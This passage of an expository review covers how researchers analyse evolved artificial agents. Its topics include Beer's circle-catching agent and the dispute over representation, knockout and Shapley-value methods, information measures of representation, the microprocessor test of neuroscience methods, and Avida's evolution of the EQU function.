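In a real trial, the agent's speed lags behind the speed on the map because its neurons take time to respond. Beer calls this lag "neuronal inertia", and it causes the scanning. The speeds on the map direct the agent back towards the object, but it overshoots and turns back again. With a circle, it eventually runs out of inertia inside a standstill region and stays there. With a diamond, a large avoidance region pushes it away before it can settle. When Beer shortened the interneurons' time constants, which reduced the lag, the agent became much worse at telling the shapes apart.

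Beer also used the map to calculate the width at which each of the other three ranges of catching should begin. He measured how far inside the standstill region the bundles were when the agent caught an ordinary circle, and assumed that the same depth would trap the agent at the other crossings. The calculated widths were fairly accurate, though he already knew of one of the ranges.

At the third level, Beer asked how the neurons produce the map. The standstill region exists because inhibition outweighs excitation when an object covers the middle five rays or all seven. Interneuron 9 drives the scans from left to right. On the last scan of a circle, interneuron 12 becomes active early and shuts down interneuron 9, which stops the agent under the circle. Beer predicted that the agent would overshoot if he cut the connection from 12 to 9 at that moment. He made the cut, and the agent avoided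 the circle much as it would a diamond.

Beer gives some neurons roles in producing movement, and these roles change during a trial. But his account of the neurons is incomplete, because it leaves interneuron 10 out of most of the analysis. Removing this neuron barely affected how well the agent avoided diamonds, but lowered its score on circles from 95.08 to 88.77 per cent. Beer attributed this drop to a small but crucial effect at one point in the behaviour.

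### The dispute over a circle detector

Beer found no evidence that the agent has a circle detector, a part that turns on when a circle is in view and makes the agent approach, though an engineer might have included one. He also found no evidence of a corner detector, or of any combination of interneurons that stood for the object's width. The same interneurons were active at several points in both circle and diamond trials. When he held objects still 75 units above the agent, it centred circles and avoided diamonds, but at 50 units it did the reverse. The network separates the two shapes only during a normal fall, so Beer attributes the distinction to the network, body and environment together.

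He accepts that the agent has internal states that make it respond differently to the same input. He objects to calling these states representations because practically every physical system has internal states, so the term would explain nothing. In his view, a state is a representation only if it stands in for something in the world and plays its role in the system by doing so.

*Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, an MIT course paper by Fitzpatrick, separately supports much of this. Fitzpatrick took up questions that Beer had posed when he first described the task in 1996, and evolved new agents with the same network layout but with rays that covered twice the angle. He objected that the task contained a shortcut. The diamonds were wider than the circles, so an agent didn't need to perceive shape, and every agent he evolved for the original task relied on width. One of them treated a circle 42.4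 units across as a diamond. "Circle detector" would therefore be the wrong name for anything inside these agents, since they detect something closer to narrowness. When he made the two shapes equally wide, he had limited success in evolving agents that could tell them apart.

Fitzpatrick looked for the mechanism by making one ray at a time register the opposite shape from the others. Only two of the seven rays had much effect, and the agent depended on the time between their signals. He then slightly perturbed each interneuron at different moments. Perturbing two of the five could reverse the outcome, but only during a short period. The state of those two neurons in that period correlated with the object's width and also determined what the agent did, so it somewhat resembled a representation. But other neurons took over when the object started on the other side, and at other times their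 state had no such meaning. Fitzpatrick agreed with Beer that the language of dynamics fitted better.

He also mentions an agent in which one neuron did go high for diamonds and low for circles, which looks like a detector to an observer. He points out that this correlation doesn't show that anything in the agent uses the neuron as a sign of the shape. But because such an agent exists, Beer's finding can't hold for all agents evolved for this task.

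Other researchers questioned whether Beer's method could have found a representation. Bullock (2003), in *Making Room for Representation*, observes that a description in terms of forces and trajectories might leave out representations even when applied to a conventional AI program built from symbols. Beer's paper doesn't include a test on a system known to contain a representation, so his negative result is weaker than his successful predictions about behaviour. Bullock also doubts that an agent's representations would have to match the categories people use to describe its task.

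The task may be too easy to settle whether the agent uses representations. Beer admits that the object is always in view, which leaves little need for anything to stand in for it. Mirolli (2012), in *Representations in Dynamical Embodied Agents*, evolved agents for simple categorisation tasks and used the same "standing in" idea of representation. He found no representations in his first experiment, but agents with no internal state could also do that task well. He then modified the task to rely more on internal state and concluded that the agents did have representations. His results suggest that whether an agent has representations depends more on the task than on whether evolution produced the network.

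In *Mind/body problems?*, de Pinedo and Noble stress that Beer has to describe his agent as a circle catcher. They accept that it contains no circle detector, but doubt that anyone given only the equations could work out what the activity was for. They think knowledge and meaning belong to the agent and its surroundings together, so people can keep using such words without looking for a matching part in the network.

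If representation means information that internal states hold beyond what the sensors supply at that moment, then it can be measured, and later researchers have proposed a way to quantify it.

### Dynamics and information in the same agent

Beer later worked with Paul Williams on an agent that has to remember an object's size. One object falls, then another, and the agent must catch the second if it is smaller than the first and avoid it otherwise. The first object is gone by the time the agent responds, so its size must have left some trace. In *Information and dynamics in brain body environment systems*, a talk at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences, Beer reports that some strategies evolved for this task depended strongly on the body, while others were largely disembodied.

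Beer and Williams analysed one agent in two ways. In the first, they calculated how much knowing each neuron's state at each moment reduced uncertainty about the objects' sizes, a measure called mutual information. This let them trace where the network stored the size of the first object. The second was a dynamical analysis like the one Beer had used on the circle catcher. Early in the second object's fall, every path moved toward the same attractor. A bifurcation then produced two attractors, and the paths that ended in catching separated from those that ended in avoidance.

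The two accounts were consistent, since one neuron carried the most information about relative size when the two groups of paths were furthest apart. But neither account is a simplified version of the other. A path describes a single trial, whereas mutual information is defined only across many trials, because it depends on how the neuron's state varies with the object's size. Mutual information also doesn't show that the rest of the agent uses the information, which was Fitzpatrick's point about the neuron that went high for diamonds.

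### How far one explanation carries

Beer analysed only the best agent from his 14 searches and left open whether the others worked the same way. Fitzpatrick's agent suggests that they may not. It too approached every object first and then caught or avoided it according to width. But when Fitzpatrick swapped the shapes in mid-fall, the swap affected the agent's response only during one limited period, after which the agent was committed. Beer's agent repeatedly made and unmade its decision, and this behaviour, one of his most striking findings, seems to be specific to that agent. The wider angle of Fitzpatrick's rays may also have contributed to the difference.

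In *May We Have Your Attention*, Goldenberg, Garcowski and Beer studied a harder task, in which an agent with nine rays had to catch two falling circles, one after the other. They had planned a dynamical analysis but postponed it because they found they didn't yet understand the task. Agents with two interneurons could do almost as well as agents with ten, which made no sense if every trial needed memory and selective attention.

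In 31 per cent of 100,000 randomly generated trials, an agent could succeed just by reacting to what it saw. In 39 per cent, the second object was out of sight when the first one landed, so the agent had to go and find it. In only about one trial in a thousand, the faster object overtook the slower one while the two were too far apart for the agent to see both.

The best agent, with ten interneurons, caught both objects in 99 per cent of all trials but in only 20 per cent of these rare trials. It seems to have followed whichever object was closer when it could no longer see both, which works in almost all other trials. The best agent with two interneurons caught both objects in 97 per cent of all trials and 68 per cent of the rare ones. Another agent, with four interneurons, mostly kept moving in the same direction after the first catch. It caught both objects in 97 per cent of the trials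 where this worked and in 46 per cent of those where it had to turn back.

These agents had evolved for the same task but were solving different parts of it, which their average scores did not show. The team calculated that an agent would probably never encounter one of the rare trials while evolving. When they added one early in training, average performance on such trials improved, but they had time to evolve only four agents of each size this way.

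Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo made a larger comparison in *The Dynamics of Social Interaction among Evolved Model Agents*. They placed two agents on a ring, each with a single sensor that responded to anything nearby. The agents had to find each other and stay together, but each could also meet a fixed object or a "shadow" that copied its partner's movements but couldn't sense anything. The sensor responded the same way to all three, so an agent had to tell them apart by how they moved. The team ran 100 evolutionary searches each for networks of two, three and four neurons, and 26 of the resulting circuits passed a retest from 36,000 starting positions.

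The team analysed one three-neuron circuit in depth. With no sensor input, the network had a single resting state. As the input rose, the network switched to a repeating cycle, and a little above half strength it switched again, to two resting states. Plots of the circuit's activity during real encounters showed that the cycle played no crucial role in picking out a partner, though it had looked like a good candidate for the mechanism. The agent simply reversed direction as its sensor turned on and off. This back-and-forth went on indefinitely with a partner doing the same, but eventually stopped with a fixed object.

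They then checked all 26 circuits and found such cycles in half of those whose agents kept crossing back and forth and in 22 per cent of those whose agents settled close together. With so few circuits, this difference could easily be due to chance. The circuits had succeeded when paired with identical copies of themselves, but when the team paired different three-neuron agents, the average score was 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some pairs worked perfectly and others not at all, and neither the cycles nor the agents' strategies predicted which pairs would work.

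The team also gave the agent they had studied in depth a decoy that moved back and forth at a fixed rate and couldn't respond to it. The agent kept crossing the decoy as if it were a partner, over a wide range of speeds and distances. This agent therefore did not recognise another agent's responses, although its behaviour in the original task alone could reasonably have suggested that it did.

### Larger networks

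Beer's circle catcher has only 14 neurons, but he says that even its dynamics are impossible to visualise in full. He therefore studied only the small part of the state space that the agent visits in normal behaviour. He could also draw a map of how the agent responds to a given shape at each position, because the position takes only two numbers and the response takes one. An agent with a camera would have thousands of inputs, so nobody could draw the equivalent map. Beer notes that many of the mathematical tools don't need pictures, but he expected that researchers would have to develop new tools for reducing the number of dimensions systematically.

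The social agents show how quickly analysis becomes harder. Two agents with three neurons each form a seven-dimensional system, and Merritt and colleagues warn that they examined only a three-dimensional slice of it. They can't rule out that the pair has attractors neither agent has alone. Analysing pairs of different agents directly was too hard, so they tried to explain how those pairs performed by using each agent's behaviour with a copy of itself.

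Researchers would probably still need to compare larger networks across runs, as they did with the small ones, because even the gradient-trained networks in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* differed internally from one run to the next.

A bigger network may also do things that Beer's agent can't. In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, Clark gives the example of a child playing the circle-and-diamond task as a video game. She may make a wrong move and know at once that it is wrong, yet be unable to stop. An explanation of her behaviour has to separate her judgement from her movements, whereas Beer's agent has only its movements. Beer's test also treats a decision as real only once it can no longer change, but people often make firm decisions and later reverse them. Clark suspects that explaining systems like the child will again require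 descriptions in terms of content, such as "she knew it was a diamond".

In *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, Brancazio and Meyer (2023) argue that small models can correct mistaken assumptions about which behaviours need internal representations, and that Beer's models can also be genuine explanations. The analysis of the circle catcher supports both points, because it correctly predicted the effects of new widths and a cut connection without referring to a representation of a circle. Nobody has yet shown that an equally complete analysis is possible for an evolved network with hundreds of neurons.

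## Knockouts and information measures in evolved neural networks

Beer followed how his whole agent changed from moment to moment, which becomes impractical as networks grow. A simpler approach is to disable parts of a network and measure what the agent can no longer do. Another is to record the parts in action and calculate how much information their states carry about the world. Researchers used the first method to find a neuron that switches an evolved agent between two kinds of behaviour, and the second to map where evolved networks store what they remember. Both methods can also suggest wrong explanations.

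### Foragers in a field of poison

In *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (2001) evolved agents that search for food on a walled 30-by-30 grid. Each trial starts with 250 items of poison scattered over the whole grid and 30 items of food scattered inside a 10-by-10 zone in the south-western corner. The agent has 150 steps. Its fitness is the number of food items it eats minus the number of poison items, divided by 30, so the best possible score is 1.

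The task is hard because the agent senses little. Four probes cover its own cell and the three cells ahead. They distinguish an empty cell from a wall or an item, but not food from poison. A fifth probe, which works like smell, distinguishes food from poison, but only when the agent is standing on the item. Anywhere else its reading is random. Eating takes a step, during which the agent can't move. Some agents also had a position sensor, which gave their coordinates but not the direction they were facing.

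Each network had between 15 and 50 neurons. Apart from the sensory neurons, every neuron was either on or off and received input from all the others. The genome listed the connection strengths. The team evolved populations of 100 agents for 10,000 to 30,000 generations.

The most successful agents alternated between exploring and grazing. While exploring, they walked in straight lines, turned at walls and ignored items to their sides. While grazing, they turned to inspect nearby items and stayed within a small area. Agents mostly explored outside the food zone and grazed inside it.

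### The command neuron

To find out what controlled the switch, the team clamped neurons on or off, much as Thompson had clamped the cells of his chip. In successful agents, one neuron controlled it. The agent explored while the team held this neuron on, even in the middle of the food, and grazed while they held it off, even where there was only poison. They called it a command neuron, a term biologists use for single cells that trigger a whole pattern of behaviour in animals such as crayfish and sea slugs.

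The team measured the effect on several aspects of behaviour. These are averages over 2,000 trials for one agent without a position sensor:

| | Normal | Neuron held on | Neuron held off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to reach the food zone | 55.7 | 53.5 | 113.8 |
| Steps to return after leaving it | 24.2 | 93.7 | 15.2 |
| Turns towards an item at its side | 22.5% | 17.1% | 30.1% |

The normal agent finds the zone almost as fast as one that always explores, and gets back to it much faster.

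Recordings showed that the neuron was usually off in and around the food zone and on elsewhere. This was true both of agents with a position sensor, where it isn't surprising, and of agents with no information about their position. When the team moved the food to the northern wall for agents with the sensor, the off region stayed in the south-western corner, and their scores fell almost to zero. When the team moved the food for agents without position information, the off region moved with it. When these agents were given two food zones, the neuron was off in both, though they had evolved with only one.

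These agents were responding to how recently they had eaten. Eating strongly inhibits the command neuron and turns it off. The neuron turns back on when its fluctuating input from the rest of the network rises about one standard deviation above average. It then excites itself and stays on until the next meal. The off periods last 4.74 steps on average. An agent therefore keeps grazing while it finds food and starts exploring soon after it stops finding any.

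The network is deterministic, so the fluctuations come from the scattered items and the random readings of the smell probe. When the team removed all the poison, the agents' performance dropped by 10 per cent, even though eating poison can only lower the score. The poison had been supplying some of the fluctuations that the memory depends on.

To test this account, the team replaced the neuron with a simple rule and left the rest of the network running. The rule turned the neuron off after each meal. At every later step, it turned the neuron back on with probability p if the agent sensed a wall and q if it didn't. With the best values, 0.8 and 0.1, the agent scored 0.39. The best evolved agent scored 0.42 with its own neuron, which behaved roughly as if p were 0.51 and q were 0.08. Since agents that only explored or only grazed scored close to zero, the rule reproduces most, but not all,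 of what the neuron contributes.

Not every evolved forager has such a neuron. A 1999 draft of the paper mentions agents that evolved with the food zone in the middle of the grid. These agents also switched between modes, but no single neuron was responsible.

### Why single knockouts mislead

In one agent without a position sensor, the command neuron was the only interneuron whose clamping noticeably lowered fitness. According to the 1999 draft, the other interneurons jointly produce the fluctuations on which the memory depends, so the agent could do without any one of them but not the whole group. The published version reports that clamping "all the other interneurons" at their average activity had no significant effect, and concludes that they only set other neurons' biases. But the accompanying graph in both versions shows the neurons clamped one at a time. It is unclear whether the team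 also clamped them together, which is the only test that could settle which account is right.

The general problem can arise with only two neurons. Suppose a network works as long as either neuron A or neuron B is intact. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so single knockouts give both neurons an importance of zero, even though removing both stops the network from working.

Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, in *Who Does What?*, showed that both single knockouts and recording can misjudge a neuron's importance, using a network of ten neurons that they had built by hand. Single knockouts missed the importance of three neurons that could stand in for one another. Recording gave a high score to a neuron whose activity correlated with the network's performance but did not affect it.

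They instead knocked out many combinations of neurons and looked for a set of contributions that would account for all the results. An algorithm assigned each neuron a contribution, added up the contributions of the intact neurons, and used a curve to convert the total into a predicted performance. It adjusted the contributions and the curve until the predictions matched the data. After the algorithm was fitted to 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations, its predictions for 230 test combinations had a correlation of 0.998 with the actual results.

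The team applied the algorithm to three of the evolved foragers. The correlations on test combinations were all above 0.99, and the command neuron scored highly in every network. The motor neurons contributed almost nothing in an agent with a position sensor. They contributed a great deal in the two others, whose memory relied on signals that the motor neurons sent back into the network. The team separated this role from movement by disconnecting the motor neurons from the other neurons while leaving them in control of the motors.

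Later work replaced the fitted contributions with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (2004) introduced this approach to knockouts. Imagine starting with every neuron disabled and restoring them one at a time. Each neuron gets credit for the change in performance when it comes back. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

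γᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ_R [ v(Sᵢ(R) ∪ {i}) − v(Sᵢ(R)) ]

- n is the number of neurons, and n! is the number of orders in which they can be restored.
- R is one of these orders, and the sum Σ_R runs over all of them.
- Sᵢ(R) is the set of neurons that come before neuron i in that order.
- v(S) is the performance of the network when only the neurons in set S are intact.

For the two neurons above, v is 0 with neither neuron and 1 with A, B or both. In each of the two possible orders, the first neuron added raises v by 1 and the second raises it by 0. Each neuron comes first in one order, so its Shapley value is (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2, and the two values add up to the performance of the whole network.

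A network that needs both neurons gives the same Shapley values, because whichever neuron is added second gets all the credit. The Shapley value alone therefore can't distinguish neurons that can replace each other from neurons that only work together. The two cases can be distinguished by taking the value of the pair treated as a single unit and subtracting the value each neuron has when the other is disabled. The result is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for neurons that can replace each other and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for neurons that only work together.

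The number of orders grows very quickly, to more than 3.6 million for ten neurons, so investigators usually sample them. The average also gives heavy weight to badly damaged networks. In a random order, on average half of the other neurons are still disabled when a given neuron is restored, and its effect then may have little to do with how the intact network operates.

### Information beyond the senses

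Knockouts show which neurons an agent depends on, but not what those neurons represent. Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018), in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, measured what neurons represent in agents that perform a version of Beer's task. A block two or four units wide falls diagonally through a world 16 units wide, and the agent has to catch the narrow blocks and avoid the wide ones. The agent has two sensors on each side, with a gap between the pairs. A single reading can't show both the block's width and its direction, so the agent has to combine readings over time.

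Hintze and colleagues count as representation only what the agent's internal states add to its current sensor readings, and write it as:

R = H(W:B|S) = H(W:B) − I(W:B:S)

W is the state of the world, B is the internal states of the "brain", and S is the sensor readings. H(W:B|S) is how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about W when S is already known. The right-hand side calculates this as the information shared by the world and the brain, minus the information shared by all three.

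Suppose a block is equally likely to drift left or right and the current reading doesn't indicate which. The uncertainty is one bit, as with a coin toss. If a node in the network always records the direction, R is one bit. If the current reading already reveals the direction, the same node adds no information and R is zero.

The three-way term I(W:B:S) is usually negative, which makes R larger than the information that the brain alone shares with the world. This happens when memory and sensors are informative only in combination. For example, a node that stores where the block was a moment ago may not indicate the block's direction by itself, but it does when combined with the current sensor reading.

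A complete description of the world would have too many states to be useful, so the team chose three concepts that they expected the agent to need: the block's size, its direction, and whether it is to the agent's left or right. They then calculated R for each concept at each of the network's ten internal nodes. The results form a table M with three rows and ten columns, where each entry is the number of bits a node holds about a concept.

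An engineer would probably give each concept its own node and leave most of the table empty. To measure how far an evolved network departs from this, the team defined two kinds of "smearedness". Both compare pairs of entries and add up the smaller value of each pair:

S_N = Σᵢ Σ_{j>k} min(Mⱼᵢ, Mₖᵢ), where i is a node and j and k are two concepts

S_C = Σᵢ Σ_{j>k} min(Mᵢⱼ, Mᵢₖ), where i is a concept and j and k are two nodes

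By these formulas, S_N is high when single nodes hold information about several concepts, and S_C is high when several nodes hold information about the same concept. The paper's prose appears to swap the two labels, so the formulas are safer to rely on.

For example, a node might hold 0.2 bits about direction, 0.5 about location and 0.3 about size. The smaller value in each pair is 0.2 for direction and location, 0.2 for direction and size, and 0.3 for location and size, so the node adds 0.7 to S_N. A node that held one bit about size and nothing else would add zero.

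### Three kinds of network

Hintze and colleagues evolved three types of network, each with ten internal nodes:

- A Markov Brain consists of logic gates. The genome determines which states each gate reads, which it writes to and what rule it applies, so the wiring itself can evolve.
- A recurrent neural network (RNN) has a fixed layout in which ten of its outputs become inputs at the next step.
- A long short-term memory network (LSTM) also has a fixed layout, but carries two sets of values forward and updates them by more complicated rules.

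Populations of Markov Brains, LSTMs and RNNs, 400 of each type, evolved for 10,000 generations. In 154 runs with Markov Brains, 64 with LSTMs and 130 with RNNs, evolution produced an agent that responded correctly in all 64 possible starting situations. Most of the analysis covers only these agents.

By both measures, Markov Brains were the least smeared and RNNs the most. In Markov Brains, a few nodes began to hold the block's direction early in evolution, whereas RNNs spread it across nearly all their nodes. The team attributes the difference to the wiring. Changing one gate in a Markov Brain affects only the states that gate writes to, but in the other two types almost everything influences everything else.

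The team also tested how well the agents coped with noise by replacing sensor readings with random ones at various rates. Markov Brains lost the least performance, followed by LSTMs and then RNNs. Hintze and colleagues conclude that smeared representations make networks vulnerable to noise. Their evidence is fairly weak, because their trend line goes through the averages of just three network types, which differ in other ways too. For instance, the nodes of a Markov Brain are either on or off, while LSTMs use continuous values. Smearedness is also a sum, so doubling every entry in the table would double it without changing how the information is spread. The experiment also doesn't show that evolved networks are tidier than trained ones, since all three types were evolved.

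Like single knockouts, the table considers nodes one at a time, so it can miss what they do together. For example, a network could store direction in whether two nodes agree, with both on or both off for left and only one on for right. Each node alone would then hold zero bits about direction, but the two together would hold one bit. The network's total R would include this bit, but the table would not.

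More fundamentally, the investigators choose the concepts in advance, and the method can't reveal one they left out. Aharonov-Barki's team discovered by moving the food that, in agents without a position sensor, the command neuron was responding to the time since the last meal. If they had instead calculated R for their foragers with "inside the food zone" as the only concept, they would probably have found plenty of information about it in the command neuron, and they would have had no reason to suspect that the neuron was responding to time.

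The same limit applies to methods that can handle much larger networks. In *Explaining the Neuroevolution of Fighting Creatures Through Virtual fMRI*, Godin-Dubois, Cussat-Blanc and Duthen studied simulated creatures with up to hundreds of hidden neurons and tens of thousands of connections. They matched neurons to particular stimuli and grouped them into modules, which helped them discover that some creatures judged distances and communicated with each other. But they could only match neurons to stimuli they had thought to test.

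### A test on a microprocessor

Investigators who study an evolved network have no known right answer to check their conclusions against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A near-identical version ran the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced its 3,510 transistors and all their connections, and built a simulator accurate enough to run the original games.

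Jonas and Kording treated the processor as an organism and three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours. They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the processor could still start each game. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games.

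A neuroscientist who saw such a pattern might conclude that some transistors are specialised for *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording call this kind of finding "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two digits, that any program can use. *Donkey Kong* differs from *Pitfall* in the instructions that the processor reads from memory. No transistor can be specialised for a game, so the experiment serves as a control for the method, and any apparent specialist is an error of interpretation.

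The other methods they tried included sorting the transistors into types by their wiring, relating the activity of single transistors to events, and estimating connections from activity. Some found real structure, such as the wiring analysis, which picked out the transistors that hold the chip's stored values. But none led to the explanation that engineering students learn, in which the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and then changes its stored values accordingly. Lack of data doesn't explain this failure, because the simulator produced about 1.5 gigabytes per second and let the investigators manipulate anything.

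How much this counts against the work on evolved agents depends on how similar the systems are. A processor is a general-purpose machine whose behaviour comes from a separate program, while a forager's behaviour comes from its own connections and sensors. Jonas and Kording also think that knockouts would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues came closer to this by measuring exploring and grazing separately. They also passed a test of understanding that Jonas and Kording suggest, describing a part so accurately that an artificial substitute can replace it. The two-number rule replaced the command neuron with a small loss of fitness.

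Jonas and Kording did not test R, but it would probably have similar problems. While a game runs, the processor's stored values must contain information about where the aliens are, beyond what the player's joystick supplies. R could show which transistors hold that information without revealing anything about how the chip fetches and carries out instructions.

### Replies to the microprocessor test

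Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, argue that part of the problem came from disabling one transistor at a time. They evolved a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections to play *Space Invaders*, using a search that could add and remove neurons and connections. A separate network compressed each game frame into six numbers. The evolved network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. To check that it was using information from the game frames, they fed it noise instead, which cut its score to 175. Shuffling its connection strengths cut the score to 129.

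Single knockouts gave a puzzling result. Disabling the output neuron that makes the agent do nothing, along with all 11 of its connections, barely affected the score. But cutting just one of those connections, the one through which the neuron inhibits itself, did more damage than cutting any other connection in the network.

An input neuron excites the "do nothing" neuron, which normally stays quiet because it inhibits itself. Without this self-inhibition, the "do nothing" neuron becomes overactive and the agent freezes. Cutting the exciting connection as well restores the agent's play. In animals, too, a second brain injury sometimes undoes the effects of the first. Evolution added a connection to cancel the harmful one instead of removing it.

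Fakhar and Hilgetag revealed this by knocking out combinations of parts and estimating Shapley values from 1,000 random orders. The self-inhibiting connection got a high positive value, and the exciting connection, which had seemed unimportant when cut alone, got a large negative one. The "do nothing" neuron ranked as the most important in the network, but the otherwise intact agent can manage well without it, so a high Shapley value doesn't mean that the agent needs the part.

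Fakhar and Hilgetag acknowledge that Shapley values don't reveal what a part computes. They used the values to decide where to look, then worked out the mechanism by examining the activity of a few neurons there. Their experiment answers the narrower complaint that single knockouts miss interactions. It doesn't show that combined knockouts would have explained the microprocessor, which has more than six million pairs of transistors, before counting larger combinations. More knockouts also wouldn't reveal that the games are programs if the experimenter still measured only whether each game starts.

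Kording has since helped to extend the approach in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025), which calculated the contributions of units to each part of a network's output, such as individual pixels or words, in networks as large as the language model Mixtral. This measures behaviour in much more detail than whether a game starts, but it is still a measure of contribution.

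### Rules for inferring a mechanism

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose a set of rules for moving from evidence of this kind to claims about mechanism. They wrote them for research on neural networks in general, drawing on mistakes that neuroscientists had already made. In outline, the rules tell investigators to:

- ask how far a result depends on the way they measured it
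- treat the choice of what to study, whether single neurons, groups or the changing state of the whole network, as a hypothesis that could be wrong
- distinguish information that is present in a network from information that the network uses
- distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does
- work out how the parts depend on one another, as well as what each does
- check what stays the same across conditions and separate networks, then reconsider the original choice of what to study.

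One of their examples is an experiment on mice preparing to make a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area on one side of the brain, its activity soon returned to its previous course. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. The two sides partly back each other up, like neurons A and B, and silencing only one side would not have shown this.

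The rule about information applies to R. Hintze and colleagues themselves suggest that an RNN probably holds some information about its surroundings from the start, simply because of its layout, and has to evolve the ability to use it. To show that an agent uses a node's information about direction, an experimenter would have to reverse the node's state during a trial and see whether the agent moves the wrong way. The noise test disturbs the sensors instead.

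The evidence for the command neuron is stronger. The team showed what the neuron does by forcing it on and off, identified what it responds to by moving the food, and replaced it with an explicit rule. They also found command neurons in separate evolutionary runs, although the roles of the other neurons varied. The account is weakest on how the neurons depend on one another, because the draft and the published paper differ on what the other interneurons contribute to the memory.

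Hu and colleagues support their rules with examples from past research, but they don't report an experiment showing that people who follow the rules find the right mechanism more often. The microprocessor would be a good test case because we already know how it works.

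## Self-copying programs with a complete record of descent

Knockouts show what the parts of an evolved system do now, but not how they got there. In nature, that history can't be observed directly because the ancestors are gone. A simulation can keep a working copy of every ancestor, so investigators can find the generation in which an ability first appeared, compare parent and child, and undo a mutation to see what depended on it.

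### How Avida works

Avida is the most widely used software for digital evolution, according to *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform* (2023). Its organisms are short programs that copy themselves. Each runs on its own simulated processor, and its genome is made of instructions drawn from a set of 26. An organism reproduces by copying its genome one instruction at a time, with occasional errors that change, add or delete an instruction. Each offspring replaces an organism in a nearby cell.

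Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used Avida to study how a complicated ability evolves. Organisms got extra running time for computing logic functions on 32-bit strings. Only one of the 26 instructions, nand, does any logic. It gives 0 where both inputs are 1 and 1 everywhere else, and an organism has to build every other logic function from it.

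The hardest function is EQU, short for "equals", which gives 1 wherever the two inputs agree. For the inputs 1100 and 1010, the answer is 1001. EQU takes at least five nand operations, and the shortest program the team could write for it had 19 instructions. Computing EQU made an organism run 32 times as fast. The eight simpler functions each multiplied its speed by 2 to 16.

Each population began as 3,600 copies of a hand-written ancestor with 50 instructions. Fifteen of the instructions handled copying and the other 35 did nothing. The ancestor could not compute any logic functions, and no single mutation could give it even the simplest one. The team ran 50 populations under identical conditions, each for a little under 16,000 generations at the ancestor's rate of reproduction. EQU evolved in 23 of them.

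### Knockout maps

To find out which instructions EQU depended on, the team took the first organism in a population to compute it and replaced each instruction in turn with one that does nothing. By recording which functions the organism lost each time, they mapped the code that each function depended on.

A short invented program shows how such a map, made before and after a mutation, reveals where a function came from. The program has two inputs, X and Y, and two storage places, A and B, which start at zero. It runs six instructions in order:

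1. Put X in A.
2. Put Y in B.
3. Add B to A.
4. Output A.
5. Double A.
6. Do nothing.

The program outputs the sum X + Y. A mutation then changes instruction 6 to "Output A", and the program now also outputs 2(X + Y). Knocking out each instruction gives this map:

| Instruction | Sum, before the mutation | Sum, after | Doubled sum, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | needed | needed | needed |
| 2 | needed | needed | needed |
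| 3 | needed | needed | needed |
| 4 | needed | needed | not needed |
| 5 | not needed | not needed | needed |
| 6 | not needed | not needed | needed |

The new function needs five instructions, but the mutation changed only instruction 6. Three of the others were already producing the sum, and instruction 5 was already there but had no effect on the output. Someone who had only the later program might wrongly suppose that instructions 5 and 6 arose together to produce the doubled sum.

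Lenski and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale in the population they studied most closely. The first organism there to compute EQU had 60 instructions, and knocking out any one of 35 destroyed the function. Eight of the 35 came from the original ancestor. The other 27 had evolved, all but one of them before any organism in the lineage could compute EQU. Twenty-two of the 35 were also needed for simpler functions.

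These counts are minimums, because single knockouts miss parts that can replace one another. In another population, the genome was partly redundant, and the map showed only 17 instructions as necessary, two fewer than in the team's own shortest program.

### The lineage that led to EQU

The team then traced the line of descent from the ancestor to the most common organism at the end of the run. Offspring differed from their parents at 344 steps along this line, and EQU appeared at step 111. Of the first 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it.

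Most of the harmful mutations were mild, but two cut fitness by more than half. One disrupted copying, and the next mutation, in a distant part of the genome, repaired the damage. The other, at step 110, destroyed the organism's ability to compute NAND, one of the simplest functions. Only two organisms had this damaged genome, but one of them was the parent of the first organism to compute EQU.

To check whether the harmful mutation at step 110 mattered or had survived only because something valuable happened next, the team reversed it in the first organism that could compute EQU. The organism could no longer compute EQU, so the mutation was necessary, at least in that genome.

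In five of the 23 successful populations, the mutation just before EQU had been harmful, and in three of those, EQU depended on that mutation. The team tested only the last step before EQU, so earlier harmful mutations may also have mattered. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013) tested more broadly whether harmful mutations can help, by comparing ordinary populations of digital organisms with populations in which the experimenters disallowed harmful mutations. The ordinary populations reached higher fitness.

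### Taking away the simpler rewards

The lineage shows that EQU came after simpler functions and reused their code, but not whether EQU could have evolved without them. To test this, the team ran another 50 populations in which only EQU earned extra running time. None evolved EQU, even though they tried more different genomes on average, about 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million in the original populations.

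The team also removed the reward for each simpler function in turn, and then for every pair, which made 36 sets of conditions with ten populations in each. EQU evolved at least once under every set, and in 124 of the 360 populations overall. That is 34 per cent, compared with 46 per cent when all the rewards were in place, and the difference could be due to chance. So EQU needed some simpler functions to build on, but did not depend on any particular one or two of them. The team did not test how many rewards they could remove before EQU stopped evolving.

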